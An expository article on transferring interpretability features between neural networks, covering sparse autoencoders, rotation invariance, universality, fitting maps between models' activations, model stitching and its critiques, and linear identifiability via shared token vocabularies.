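# Transferring features between neural networks, and why comparing them needs a stable vocabulary

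## Features, dictionaries and why two networks cannot be compared directly

Feature transfer means taking a feature that researchers have found in one trained neural network and locating its counterpart in another. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal numbers as well as its answers. Finding features takes a lot of compute and human attention, so reusing the results in the next model would save work. Transfer is difficult because two networks can learn the same thing, or even compute exactly the same function, and still store it in different coordinates.

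A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a network computes at one layer for one position in the input is an activation, a vector with *d* entries, where *d* is the model's width at that layer. Most recent work on feature transfer concerns language models, so this section first explains how text becomes a vector.

### From text to vectors and back

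A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer, which the developers fix before training, cuts the text into tokens from a finite list called the token vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare one usually breaks into several. The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token, and the model starts by looking up the rows for the tokens in its input. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

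If two models share a tokenizer, row 1,000 of the embedding corresponds to the same piece of text in both. The numbers in that row will still differ, because each model learned them separately from random starting values.

Between the two ends of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, runs the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a running sum. With normalisation left out, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

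$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h'_k$ is the stream just after the attention module of layer $k$ has added its output. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Since every module adds to the same vector, a researcher can tap the stream between any two layers and obtain the total of everything computed up to that point.

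A transformer uses attention to draw on past context. At each position, the attention module computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every earlier position, and uses the resulting weights to mix the corresponding value vectors. The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so they remain available, but memory use grows with the length of the text.

A state-space model such as Mamba does not use attention. It carries a fixed-size state from token to token, partly overwriting it at each step. In Mamba, the current token determines how much of the old state is kept and how much new information is added. Memory use therefore does not grow with the length of the text, but the past is available only in compressed form. Mamba's layers still add their outputs to a residual stream, so there is a vector at each layer and position to compare with a transformer's, even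 though the two are computed differently.

### Features as directions

Researchers would like to turn an activation into a list of the properties it encodes, such as that the text is French, the sentence is a question, or a bracket is still open. They mostly can't do this by reading single coordinates, or neurons, because each neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. Each feature then cannot have its own coordinate, and the features' directions have to overlap a little.

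The linear representation hypothesis puts the feature in a direction instead. On this view an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

in which $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. The strong version holds that all concepts work this way, and the weak version that some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one, among them features spread over several interacting subspaces. Feature transfer does not need the strong version. It needs what Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, take as their working assumption, that both models store enough features as directions and arrange them in a similar way.

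Two simple tools rely on this picture. A probe is a classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read a chosen property from activations. Good accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A steering vector is added to activations to change the model's behaviour. For instance, to make a model answer in another language, Chen and colleagues subtract the average activation on English tokens from the average on target-language tokens and scale the difference to unit length.

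Both tools require somebody to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network, trained separately on a large collection of activations from one place in the model, that learns to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

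The first equation is the encoder. It produces $n$ non-negative numbers, with $n$ several times the width of the model, and in the simplest case the function $\sigma$ just sets negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$, which are the rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each in the amount $f_i(x)$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

on average over the collection, so the SAE pays for a bad reconstruction and also for every entry it switches on. Researchers usually hold each $d_i$ at length one. Otherwise the SAE could cut the second cost by shrinking all the $f_i$ and lengthening the $d_i$ to match, with no gain in sparsity. The Top-k variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values of the encoder's output.

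The list of directions is the feature dictionary. Each entry consists of a column of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which detects the feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction the entry contributes to the sum. Entries come without labels, so people or automated pipelines collect the texts on which $f_i$ is largest and work out what they have in common. The index $i$ is arbitrary and reflects only the entry's position when training began.

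Researchers commonly judge a reconstruction by its explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the activations' total squared deviation from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores one, always guessing the mean scores zero, and anything worse than guessing the mean scores below zero.

### The same function in different coordinates

Given a dictionary for each of two models, we cannot compare the directions directly to see which agree, however good the dictionaries are.

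Take two linear layers in a row, $h = xW_1$ and $y = hW_2$, and any invertible matrix $M$. Replace $W_1$ by $W_1M$ and $W_2$ by $M^{-1}W_2$. The activation in the middle is now $hM$, and the output is

$$(xW_1M)(M^{-1}W_2) = xW_1W_2,$$

exactly as before. No test on inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart. Inside, every direction that $M$ does not happen to fix has moved. A feature that lay along $v$ now lies along $vM$. A probe that read a property with the column vector $w$ has to become $M^{-1}w$, because $(hM)(M^{-1}w) = hw$. So the direction that expresses a feature and the direction that detects it change by different rules, unless $M$ is a rotation or a reflection, in which case the two rules coincide.

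Suppose the first network stores "the text is French" along (1, 0) and "the verb is in the past tense" along (0, 1), and let $M$ be a quarter turn. In the second network, French then lies along (0, 1) and the past tense along (−1, 0). Adding the first network's French vector, (1, 0), to the second network's activations would leave the French feature unchanged and push the text away from the past tense, even though the two networks behave identically. If the networks also differ in width, their vectors have different numbers of entries, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

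A real transformer allows less freedom than this because it has a nonlinear normalisation step before each attention module and each MLP. In many recent models this step is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation $R$ doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result: $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xR) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)R$. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so this equality no longer holds. That leaves only rotations and reflections, plus a harmless rescaling of the whole stream. Ashkboos and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a change leaves a transformer's output intact. *QuaRot* (2024) restates the theorem with the condition that any learned scale on individual coordinates must first be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices.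 The embeddings, all the layers and the output head must also share the same rotation, as *ARO* (2026) points out.

LayerNorm, the older form of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the entries. That singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so an arbitrary rotation no longer passes through unchanged. This is a fairly minor obstacle, because subtracting the average is multiplication by a fixed matrix. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the formula for moving this matrix into the adjacent linear layers, which leaves an RMSNorm.

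Restricting $M$ to rotations is useful because rotations preserve lengths and angles. If two features are nearly parallel in one network, they are nearly parallel in every rotated copy of it, whereas a general $M$ could put them at right angles.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a 200-million-parameter transformer with a version of RMSNorm. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The test loss was about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error), and the rotation increased it very slightly, by far less than it varies between training runs with different seeds.

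Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also found that in the ordinary trained model, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that took extreme values. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a strong feature should spread over many coordinates if the coordinates of the stream are truly arbitrary. Training evidently favours some axes. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They suspect, but do not claim to have proved, that the cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update for each weight separately. The follow-up post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains why this is plausible. If one rotates the parameters, trains, and rotates back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. Still, a preference for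 certain axes does not give those axes a shared meaning across models. For example, coordinate 412 may be an outlier in two models and carry unrelated information in each.

### Convergent learning and universality

Inside an MLP, or in a layer of an image network, there is much less freedom to choose the axes. A nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, acts on each unit separately, so the units are not an arbitrary choice of axes. They can still be renumbered, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) began from this observation. If two separately trained networks differed only in the numbering of their units, some one-to-one matching of units should line them up.

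Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design (a lightly modified AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012) on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then measured how strongly each unit of one network correlated with each unit of another over the validation images, and searched for the assignment with the highest total correlation. Some units had a nearly perfect match, but 17% of those in the first convolutional layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

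One possible explanation was that two networks might represent the same features with different numbers of units. If one had six face detectors and the other five, for example, one detector would always be left over. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the one-to-one rule and predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. On average, about 4.7 of the 96 units in the first layer and 2.5 of the 256 in the second were enough to predict a unit almost as accurately as using all of them. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not say why. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the particular units that span them. The evidence comes mainly from the early layers, and from networks with identical design and data, which are the easiest to compare.

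Later researchers studied this question under the name universality. The answer affects how much studying one model can reveal about others. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) raises the possibility of a periodic table of circuits that researchers could consult when a new model arrives. A circuit is a group of connected features that together perform a computation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share only common principles, and each model implements them with features that are to some extent arbitrary.

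Chughtai and colleagues tested both forms on networks small enough to analyze completely. The task was to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for example two ways of shuffling five objects, and name the result. The networks consistently learned the same algorithm, which turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and reads off the answer. But a group has several suitable families of matrices, called irreducible representations, and which ones a network used, and how many, changed with the random seed. The researchers count this as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

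Definitions of strong and weak universality vary. Chen and colleagues take strong universality to mean that good models share every feature, and they count it as support for the weak form when two models share many. If models share many features, most attempts to transfer one should succeed. But models that share only principles may have no counterpart for a particular feature, just as a network that solved the shuffling task with one family of matrices has nothing that corresponds to another family. Chen and colleagues' usage is therefore more useful for judging transfer experiments. Under either definition, even strong universality would leave the coordinates arbitrary, so researchers would still have to fit a map between the two spaces, either a pure rotation (the orthogonal Procrustes method) or a more flexible affine function.

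### Two kinds of vocabulary

To fit or check such a map, a researcher needs something outside the coordinates that means the same in both models. The two main candidates are the token vocabulary and a feature dictionary, which can also be called a vocabulary. The token vocabulary is exact, public and fixed once the developers have chosen it, but it defines only the model's inputs and outputs, and models from different families often have different token lists. A feature dictionary describes the middle of the network, where the comparison has to take place. But it is learned, and a second SAE trained on the same activations from another seed does not produce quite the same features.

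The literature has no settled term for the degree to which a vocabulary entry, whether a token or a dictionary feature, keeps its meaning when the seed, the model or the architecture changes. We call this "vocabulary stability". The more stable a vocabulary is, the better it can serve as a common reference between networks.

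## Fitting and checking a map between two models

To fit a map between two models, a researcher runs both on the same text, records each model's activations at a chosen layer, and uses regression to predict one set from the other. The regression takes a few lines of code. Choosing which layers to pair is harder, and showing that a good fit means a particular feature has carried over is harder still.

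### Pairing the activations

Let row $i$ of a matrix $X$ be model A's activation at position $i$ of the text, and let row $i$ of $Y$ be model B's activation at the same position. With $n$ positions, $X$ is $n \times d_A$ and $Y$ is $n \times d_B$. The rows of the two matrices correspond because row $i$ of each comes from the same token in the same context, but the columns have no such correspondence.

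If the models share a tokenizer, this correspondence is exact. Otherwise, one model may split a word that the other keeps whole, and from there on the positions no longer line up. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, compare models from three families and keep only the last position of each prompt, because no other position has access to the whole text. This also avoids the mismatch, but a 200-token prompt yields one pair of activations instead of 200.

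Before fitting the map, researchers set aside some of the text for testing. Holding out whole documents is safer than holding out random positions, because neighbouring positions share nearly all their context and would make the test too easy. Researchers also usually subtract each column's mean from $X$ and $Y$ and add model B's mean back after mapping, which makes the map affine.

### Three objectives

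Least squares is the most permissive of the standard choices:

$$\min_W \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2, \qquad W = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. $W$ can be any $d_A \times d_B$ matrix, so the two models can have different widths. It can rotate the activations, stretch them, merge two directions into one or drop a direction. When A is the narrower model, the mapped activations span at most $d_A$ of B's $d_B$ dimensions.

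All this freedom has a cost. Between two models of width 2,000, $W$ has four million entries. With fewer pairs than dimensions, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, many matrices fit equally well, and the best of them will usually reproduce the training activations exactly, even if someone has scrambled the pairs. Ridge regression limits this by charging for large entries:

$$\min_W \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2, \qquad W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

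The penalty shrinks the map most along directions in which A's activations vary little, where the data provide the least evidence. This is usually sensible, but a rare feature that the researcher wants to transfer may lie in such a direction, and the penalty then weakens it. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ by comparing several values on text that is in neither the training nor the test set.

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections:

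$$\min_R \lVert XR - Y\rVert_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R = I.$$

To solve it, take the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = USV^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $s_i$. The answer is $R = UV^\top$. The reason is short. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert XR - Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y),$$

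and the first two terms don't depend on $R$, because a rotation preserves lengths. What remains is to make the trace as large as possible. Substituting the decomposition turns it into $\sum_i s_i z_{ii}$, where $Z = V^\top R^\top U$ is itself orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds one, so the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity, and that means $R = UV^\top$.

A rotation requires the two models' activations to have the same width. If the widths differ, a researcher can append zeros to the narrower activations or project the wider ones onto their main directions, which loses some information. Because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, a good Procrustes fit shows that the activations have similar geometry in both models, which a good least-squares fit does not. If least squares does much better on held-out text, the models may share the information but not the geometry.

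### A quarter turn

Suppose that on three inputs model A produces the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that model B produces (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1) on the same three. The cosine of every matched pair is zero, so a direct comparison would suggest that the models have nothing in common. Now compute (skipping the subtraction of means, which would not change the answer)

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

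Its singular values are 3 and 1, with

$$U = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^\top = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This $R$ is a quarter turn. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), (0, 1) to (−1, 0) and (1, 1) to (−1, 1), with no error.

Suppose we instead pair A's three activations with (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), which are B's activations in the wrong order. The best orthogonal map is now a reflection that flips the first coordinate. It gets one of the three pairs exactly right and leaves a squared error of 2, out of a total squared length of 4 in $Y$. Least squares on the same pairs reduces the error to 4/3. Neither map is meaningful, and the more flexible one fits the wrong pairs better. This is why a fit needs a test on held-out text and a comparison with shuffled pairs.

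### Choosing the layers

The simplest rule is to match layers by relative depth, for example by pairing the layer a third of the way through one model with the layer a third of the way through the other. Alternatively, a researcher can score every pair of layers for similarity and use the highest-scoring pair.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is one such score. The researcher first reduces each model's activations to the directions that carry most of the variance. The researcher then finds one direction in each model such that the activations along the two, over the same inputs, correlate as strongly as possible, then another pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. To choose layers, Chen and colleagues fix a layer in one model and take the layer of the other with the highest score, which pairs layer 6 of GPT-2 small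 with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids pairing directions. For each model one tabulates how similar the activation on every input is to the activation on every other input, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree. With centred columns, its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

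Rotating either model's activations changes neither score, so both are exactly 1 in the quarter-turn example. The scores treat stretching differently. Canonical correlations are unaffected by any invertible linear change, so a direction with almost no variance counts as much as one with a lot. SVCCA therefore discards the low-variance directions first. CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Neither score produces a map, so the researcher still has to fit one.

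Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested how well such scores find the right layer in image classifiers, where the right answer is known. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks (a convolutional design) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks of the same design differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked up the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. Some of their methods involve stitching, in which the first layers of one network feed, through a map, into the remaining layers of the other.

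| Method | Correct layer, ResNet-18 | Correct layer, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Least-squares map, judged by its error | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Least-squares map, judged by accuracy after stitching | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Map trained on the task, judged by accuracy after stitching | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 12.5% | 8.3% |
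| Guessing among 8 or 12 blocks | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Projection-weighted CCA, a relative of SVCCA, did no better than guessing. Balogh and Jelasity did not test SVCCA itself, but the result is a reason to check a layer chosen by SVCCA against its neighbours by fitting a map to each layer and comparing the held-out errors. CKA's advantage was much smaller on the transformers, which are closer in design to language models.

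Perhaps there is no single right layer to find. Sudakov and colleagues propose a method, MATCHA, that predicts every layer of the target model from a mixture of all the source model's layers. For one prompt, stack the source activations into a matrix $H$ with one row per layer. The method computes

$$\alpha(H) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(HW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{k}}\right), \qquad Z = \alpha(H)\,H\,W, \qquad \hat H_{\text{target}} = Z + \mathrm{FF}(Z).$$

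$Q$ has one learned row of length $k$ for each target layer. The matrix $\alpha$ has a row for each target layer and a column for each source layer. Each row's weights add up to one, so $\alpha$ shows which source layers contribute to which target layer. $W$ maps the mixture from the source model's width to the target model's, and FF is a small two-layer network. Training minimises the squared error on the target activations. Because $\alpha$ depends on $H$, the correspondence between layers can change from prompt to prompt.

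Sudakov and colleagues fitted such maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to eight billion parameters each. They trained the maps on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 varied instructions. One measure was how often a mapped activation on a held-out prompt lay closer to the target model's activation for that prompt than to its activation for any other. Between models of equal depth, this happened 83% of the time with MATCHA, compared with 73% for an otherwise similar map that used relative depth. The learned weights mostly followed relative depth but spread over a band of neighbouring layers. The gains were largest between models from different families.

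The test closest to practical use was a probe for hallucination. For each target model, the researchers trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations whether it would answer a trivia question correctly. They kept the probe from the best layer and applied it, unchanged, to activations mapped from a source model. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

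| Method | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth, same training | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Layer weights from CKA, same training | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
| Relative depth, separate linear regressions | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |

The improvement is modest, and in the middle column it is no larger than the variation between training runs. The results don't include a probe trained directly on the source model, so we can't tell how much accuracy is lost in the transfer. An AUC below 0.7 might also be mostly due to questions that are hard for one model tending to be hard for another.

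The two relative-depth rows in the table pair the same layers and differ only in the map and how it was fitted. Yet the gap between these two rows is larger in every column than the gap between relative depth and MATCHA. The amount of data probably matters. A separate regression for each layer has about 1,000 training pairs, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of these models, whereas a projection shared by all layers is fitted to the pairs from every layer.

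Sudakov and colleagues cut each trained map down to its most heavily weighted source layers and found that accuracy fell, most of all when only one layer was kept. They took this as evidence that the correspondence is many-to-many. But they had trained the maps to use many layers, so some loss was to be expected. Neighbouring points in a residual stream are also similar, since each layer only adds to what is already there. A band of weights could therefore come either from averaging several noisy copies of the same information or from information that is spread across layers.

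### Tests from weak to strong

A map can have a low error over all activations even if one particular feature of model A has no counterpart in model B. Researchers can check for a counterpart in several ways, but the easiest checks give the weakest evidence.

Comparing directions is the check that takes the least computation. If $v$ is the direction that expresses the feature in A, then $vW$ is the predicted direction in B, and its cosine with a candidate, such as an entry in B's feature dictionary, measures how closely they align. Random directions provide the control. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.03, but the best of 30,000 random candidates reaches roughly 0.13, so if the candidate was found by search, the control has to search as many random directions. The control should also draw its directions from the activations'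 own distribution, because activations are concentrated in some parts of the space and directions spread evenly over all of it give too low a baseline. A high cosine does not show that the two features are active on the same inputs, because the direction that expresses a feature can differ from the direction that detects it.

To compare activity, one records how strongly the feature in A and the candidate in B respond to the same inputs, then correlates the two sets of responses. Li and colleagues matched the units of their image networks this way. This method doesn't need a map, so a poorly fitted one can't distort the result. Shuffling the pairs, so that A's response to one input is matched with B's response to another, shows how high the best correlation can get by chance. An untrained copy of B is also a useful control, because random weights still produce activations that depend on the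 current token, and a feature that responds to a single word may correlate strongly with one of them. Correlation cannot separate properties that always occur together in the test data. If every picture of a zero has a red background, a detector of red and a detector of round shapes respond to the same pictures.

Reconstruction tests the map as a whole by measuring how much of the variance in B's activations on held-out text the mapped activations explain. The shuffled control here refits the map on scrambled pairs, which should bring the held-out score down to zero or below. A map fitted from an untrained version of A shows how much of the score comes from the identity of the current token alone. A reconstruction that explains 95% of the variance could still be missing a feature that accounts for a thousandth of it. The trivia test above is more specific, because it checks whether the mapped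 activations preserve the one property that the probe reads.

After stitching, researchers can measure the loss on the task, which for a language model is next-token prediction. This shows whether B's later layers can use the activations mapped from A, and so gives more weight to errors that affect the output. Chen and colleagues run this check on the maps they fit in each direction between two models. The average loss can be good even when a rare feature transfers badly, because few tokens depend on that feature. A trainable map may also solve part of the task by itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this unwanted learning by stitching from a randomly initialised network.

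The most demanding test is an intervention. If adding $v$ to A's activations makes A answer in French, then adding $vW$ to B's should make B do the same. Almost any sufficiently large vector changes a model's output, so the control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer. A vector sent through a map fitted on shuffled pairs is a better control. The researcher should also check that B's answers remain coherent and that unrelated behaviour stays the same. Success shows only that the direction can produce the behaviour in B. Testing whether B normally relies on the direction requires removing it and checking whether the behaviour weakens.

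### Stitching and its critics

Stitching began with image networks. In *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) tested whether two representations, such as those of two separately trained versions of one convolutional network, capture the same visual information. They joined part of one network to part of another with a trainable layer, and counted the representations as equivalent if the hybrid performed as well as the originals. Miglani (2019), in *Comparing learned representations of deep neural networks*, reported that linear transformations relate the hidden representations of image networks with different architectures.

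Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, made stitching a general method for comparing networks. They froze both halves, trained only the layer between them on the classification task, and compared the hybrid's accuracy with that of the receiving network. They found that networks trained in ordinary ways are typically "stitching-connected", meaning that they can be joined with little loss of accuracy. This supported what they called the Anna Karenina hypothesis, that all successful models end up with roughly the same internal representations.

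The first sign of trouble with stitching was that it worked even between layers that few people would expect to represent the same things. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) obtained high accuracy when they connected a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, then built cases in which the networks could not have encoded the same information. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to name the colour of a plain patch with no digit in it. They ran the patches through the first layers of the colour network and trained a stitch so that the digit network would sort the output into ten classes, one per colour. The digit network alone scored 99% on digits, and the hybrid scored 100% on colours at every layer they tried.

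Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with random noise. They chose ten random vectors, one for each class, scattered noisy copies around them, and stitched these into the digit network, again with full success. They repeated this with 1,000 classes and a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Accuracy was under 5% when they stitched before either of the first two blocks, 97% before the third, and 100% after that, compared with the network's 76% on real photographs. In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself so that it classified each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on.

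Smith and colleagues explain that the activations in all these cases form one cluster per class, and that a linear map can carry ten clusters onto ten others whatever the clusters represent. When they added noise until the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. They acknowledge that some of these experiments are far from ordinary use, because the stitch learned a different task from the one the receiving network was trained on. But they also tested the usual setting, using coloured digits whose class could be identified from either colour or shape. A network that had learned to use only colour was fully compatible with one that had learned to use only shape.

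Balogh and Jelasity found a related problem inside single networks. They joined the output of a ResNet's last block to the point just after its first block, trained the stitch on the task, and recovered essentially all of the original accuracy. They then trained a detector to distinguish the activations that normally occur at that point from unusual ones, and it separated the stitched activations from the normal ones perfectly. The later layers were therefore giving correct answers from inputs unlike those they normally receive. When similarity was measured by the task accuracy of the stitched network, a layer's best match was itself in only 64% of cases for the ResNets and 24% for the vision transformers, compared with 100% for every other method they tested.

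Their remedy is to fit the map to the target's activations, as least squares does, and to use task performance only as a check afterwards. This fit does not reward activations that the target would never produce. Chen and colleagues also fit to activations, but their reason is practical, since training on next-token loss would mean passing gradients through the later layers of both models. Fitting to activations can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore. Balogh and Jelasity still consider a task-trained stitch suitable for showing that two representations differ, because its failure means that even a permissive method could not match them. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, because a failed stitch may only mean that training did not find a map that exists.

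Fitting to activations does not fully remove the problem. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained an image classifier on photographs with a few added coloured pixels that revealed the class. This network relied on the pixels so heavily that it did little better than chance without them. Using images with the pixels present, they stitched it into a classifier trained on the unaltered photographs. At the deeper layers the hybrid agreed closely with that classifier, even when they fitted the stitch to activations. Both networks had sorted the same images into the same classes, so their activations could be matched well even though one had used the pixels and the other the objects.

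Athanasiadis and colleagues tell such networks apart by changing the images used for fitting. They start from random noise and adjust the image until the first network's activation nearly matches its activation on a real photograph. If the second network depends on the same cues, its activation on the synthetic image should also resemble its activation on the photograph, and a stitch fitted on synthetic images will still work on real ones. If it depends on other cues, the synthetic images provide the wrong targets for fitting the stitch. With this procedure, agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary classifier quickly fell to chance at deeper layers, while two ordinary classifiers with different seeds remained much more compatible.

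They have tried this only on image classifiers, and they point out that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the result against. Applying the method to language models is harder because text consists of separate tokens, which one cannot adjust by small amounts. A simpler precaution for text is to evaluate the map on passages in which the likely cues disagree. For instance, if French examples in the training text were mostly recipes, a researcher can test the mapped French feature on French legal documents and English recipes.

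## The token vocabulary as a common reference

A map fitted on activations depends on the text that a researcher runs through the two models. If the models share a tokenizer, the researcher can also fit a map on pairs of vectors from their weights, because each token has its own vector in both embeddings and both unembeddings. The models' outputs also correspond token by token, because both models express their predictions as scores for the same tokens.

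### From equal predictions to a linear map

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2021) shows that if models A and B give every token the same probability after every text, and the tokens are varied enough, then the models' final activations must agree up to a linear map.

Let $h_A(x)$ be the row vector that model A's unembedding multiplies at the end of the text $x$, and let $u^A_t$ be the unembedding's column for token $t$. Leaving out any bias,

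$$\log p_A(t \mid x) = h_A(x)\,u^A_t - \log Z_A(x).$$

The last term makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the scores of all the tokens, but it has the same value for each of them, so it disappears if we subtract the log-probability of a fixed reference token, numbered 0:

$$\log \frac{p_A(t \mid x)}{p_A(0 \mid x)} = h_A(x)\,(u^A_t - u^A_0).$$

Now put the differences $u^A_t - u^A_0$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $D_A$, and build $D_B$ from the same tokens in the same order. Equal probabilities mean that

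$$h_A(x)\,D_A = h_B(x)\,D_B \quad\text{for every } x.$$

The tokens are varied enough if the columns of $D_B$ span all of model B's dimensions. In that case $D_B$ has a right inverse $D_B^{+}$, with $D_B D_B^{+} = I$, and multiplying both sides by it gives

$$h_B(x) = h_A(x)\,M, \qquad M = D_A D_B^{+}.$$

$M$ depends only on the two unembeddings, so the same matrix works for every text. A model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions should meet the condition easily.

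$M$ does not have to be a rotation. Suppose two models have width 2, the columns of $D_A$ are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of $D_B$ are (2, 0) and (0, 1). If B's first coordinate is always half of A's and their second coordinates are equal, the models make identical predictions, and $M$ halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Angles between features can therefore differ between the two models.

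### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two separately trained language models never agree exactly, and the conclusion weakens quickly once they don't. Let $e(x) = h_A(x)D_A - h_B(x)D_B$ be the remaining differences in the log-ratios. Repeating the last step gives

$$h_A(x)\,M = h_B(x) + e(x)\,D_B^{+}.$$

If $D_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, the norm of the error can be as large as $\lVert e(x)\rVert$ divided by the smallest singular value of $D_B$. The component along a direction that barely affects the unembedding's output can therefore be almost arbitrary.

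For example, suppose both models have columns (1, 0) and (0, 0.001), and both store the same quantity in their first coordinate. The second coordinate runs from −1 to 1 and encodes whether the text is French in model A, but whether it contains a number in model B. The models' log-ratios differ by at most 0.002, so no probability differs by more than about 0.2% of its value. The columns still span both dimensions, so the theorem's condition holds, but no map can recover B's second coordinate from A's activation.

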